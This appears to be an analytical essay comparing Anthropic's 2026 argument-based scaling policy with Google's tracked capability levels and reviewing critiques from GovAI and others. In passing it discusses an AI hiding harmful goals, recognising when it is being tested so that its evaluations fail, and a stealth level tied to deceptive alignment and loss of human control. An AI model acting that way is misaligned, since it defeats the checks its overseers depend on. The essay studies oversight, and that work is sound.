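When Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model was dangerous, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This addresses the risk from its own models, at a cost it found reasonable. It does little about other developers' models, because a company that says it isn't sure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its rivals to pay for the same protections.

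### Arguments in place of levels

Anthropic responded by changing the requirements in its policy. Earlier versions listed the controls required for each safety level. The 2026 policy still uses levels to describe current protections, but Anthropic judged a list written in advance for future models "overly rigid". For each capability threshold, the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make.

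Requiring developers to show that a model is not dangerous makes sense when nobody knows where danger begins, because they don't need to know exactly where that point is. Their argument also has to deal with whatever the model can do, whereas a list of dangers covers only those its writers foresaw.

Anthropic's August risk report makes an argument of this kind, with eight main claims about misaligned AI. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe harmful goals that affect their behaviour across many situations without the company knowing. Four separate lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Anthropic judges that each line shows only that such goals are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

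Several weak pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they can fail separately. If each of four checks had a 30% chance of missing a hidden goal, and the misses were unrelated, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If all four would miss it for the same reason, such as the AI recognising when people are testing it, the chance would stay at 30%. Readers would therefore need to know how much the checks' weaknesses overlap, and those weaknesses are most likely to overlap when the danger is hidden. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent of the model under review.

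GovAI points out that the old policy set out protections for two levels beyond current models, while the new one does so only for the next level. The new policy also moves further from fixed scores that outsiders could check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objected that a policy built on flexibility and a "strong argument", which the company can rewrite at any time, ultimately depends on trust.

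Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, outsiders often lack the information to judge. For example, Anthropic based its November declaration on forecasts, and Zinner noted that the company had kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

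### Tracked levels

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" below its existing critical capability levels, for capabilities that might cause significant but not severe harm. Google already used alerts to warn that a model was nearing a critical level, but each tracked level is a separate threshold with its own risk assessment.

Google has set two such levels so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and closely resembles the lower of the two levels that Google set for deceptive alignment in 2025. Here too, a model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including from its own staff's use of the model, and adds protections if the risk is too high.

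The wording "cannot rule out" means the threshold includes the zone of ambiguity. Google can act once it can no longer show that a model is safe, without first showing that it is dangerous. The level is therefore useful as an early warning wherever the danger point turns out to be.

The stealth level is hard to apply. GovAI's reviewer welcomed the framework's tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe, but called the stealth definition "notably vague" and could not tell which tests would decide whether a model had reached that level. The framework also does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, which is the only difference between its two levels for weapons. It does not specify when outside experts must take part.

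Google may also wait to choose protections until a model reaches a level, because it can't always predict which ones the model will need. That could be too late if the level is close to the danger point. The protections apply more to use than to development. Google needs an acceptable risk assessment before it releases a model that has reached the stealth level or puts it to high-risk use inside the company, but the framework does not require one before Google develops the model further.
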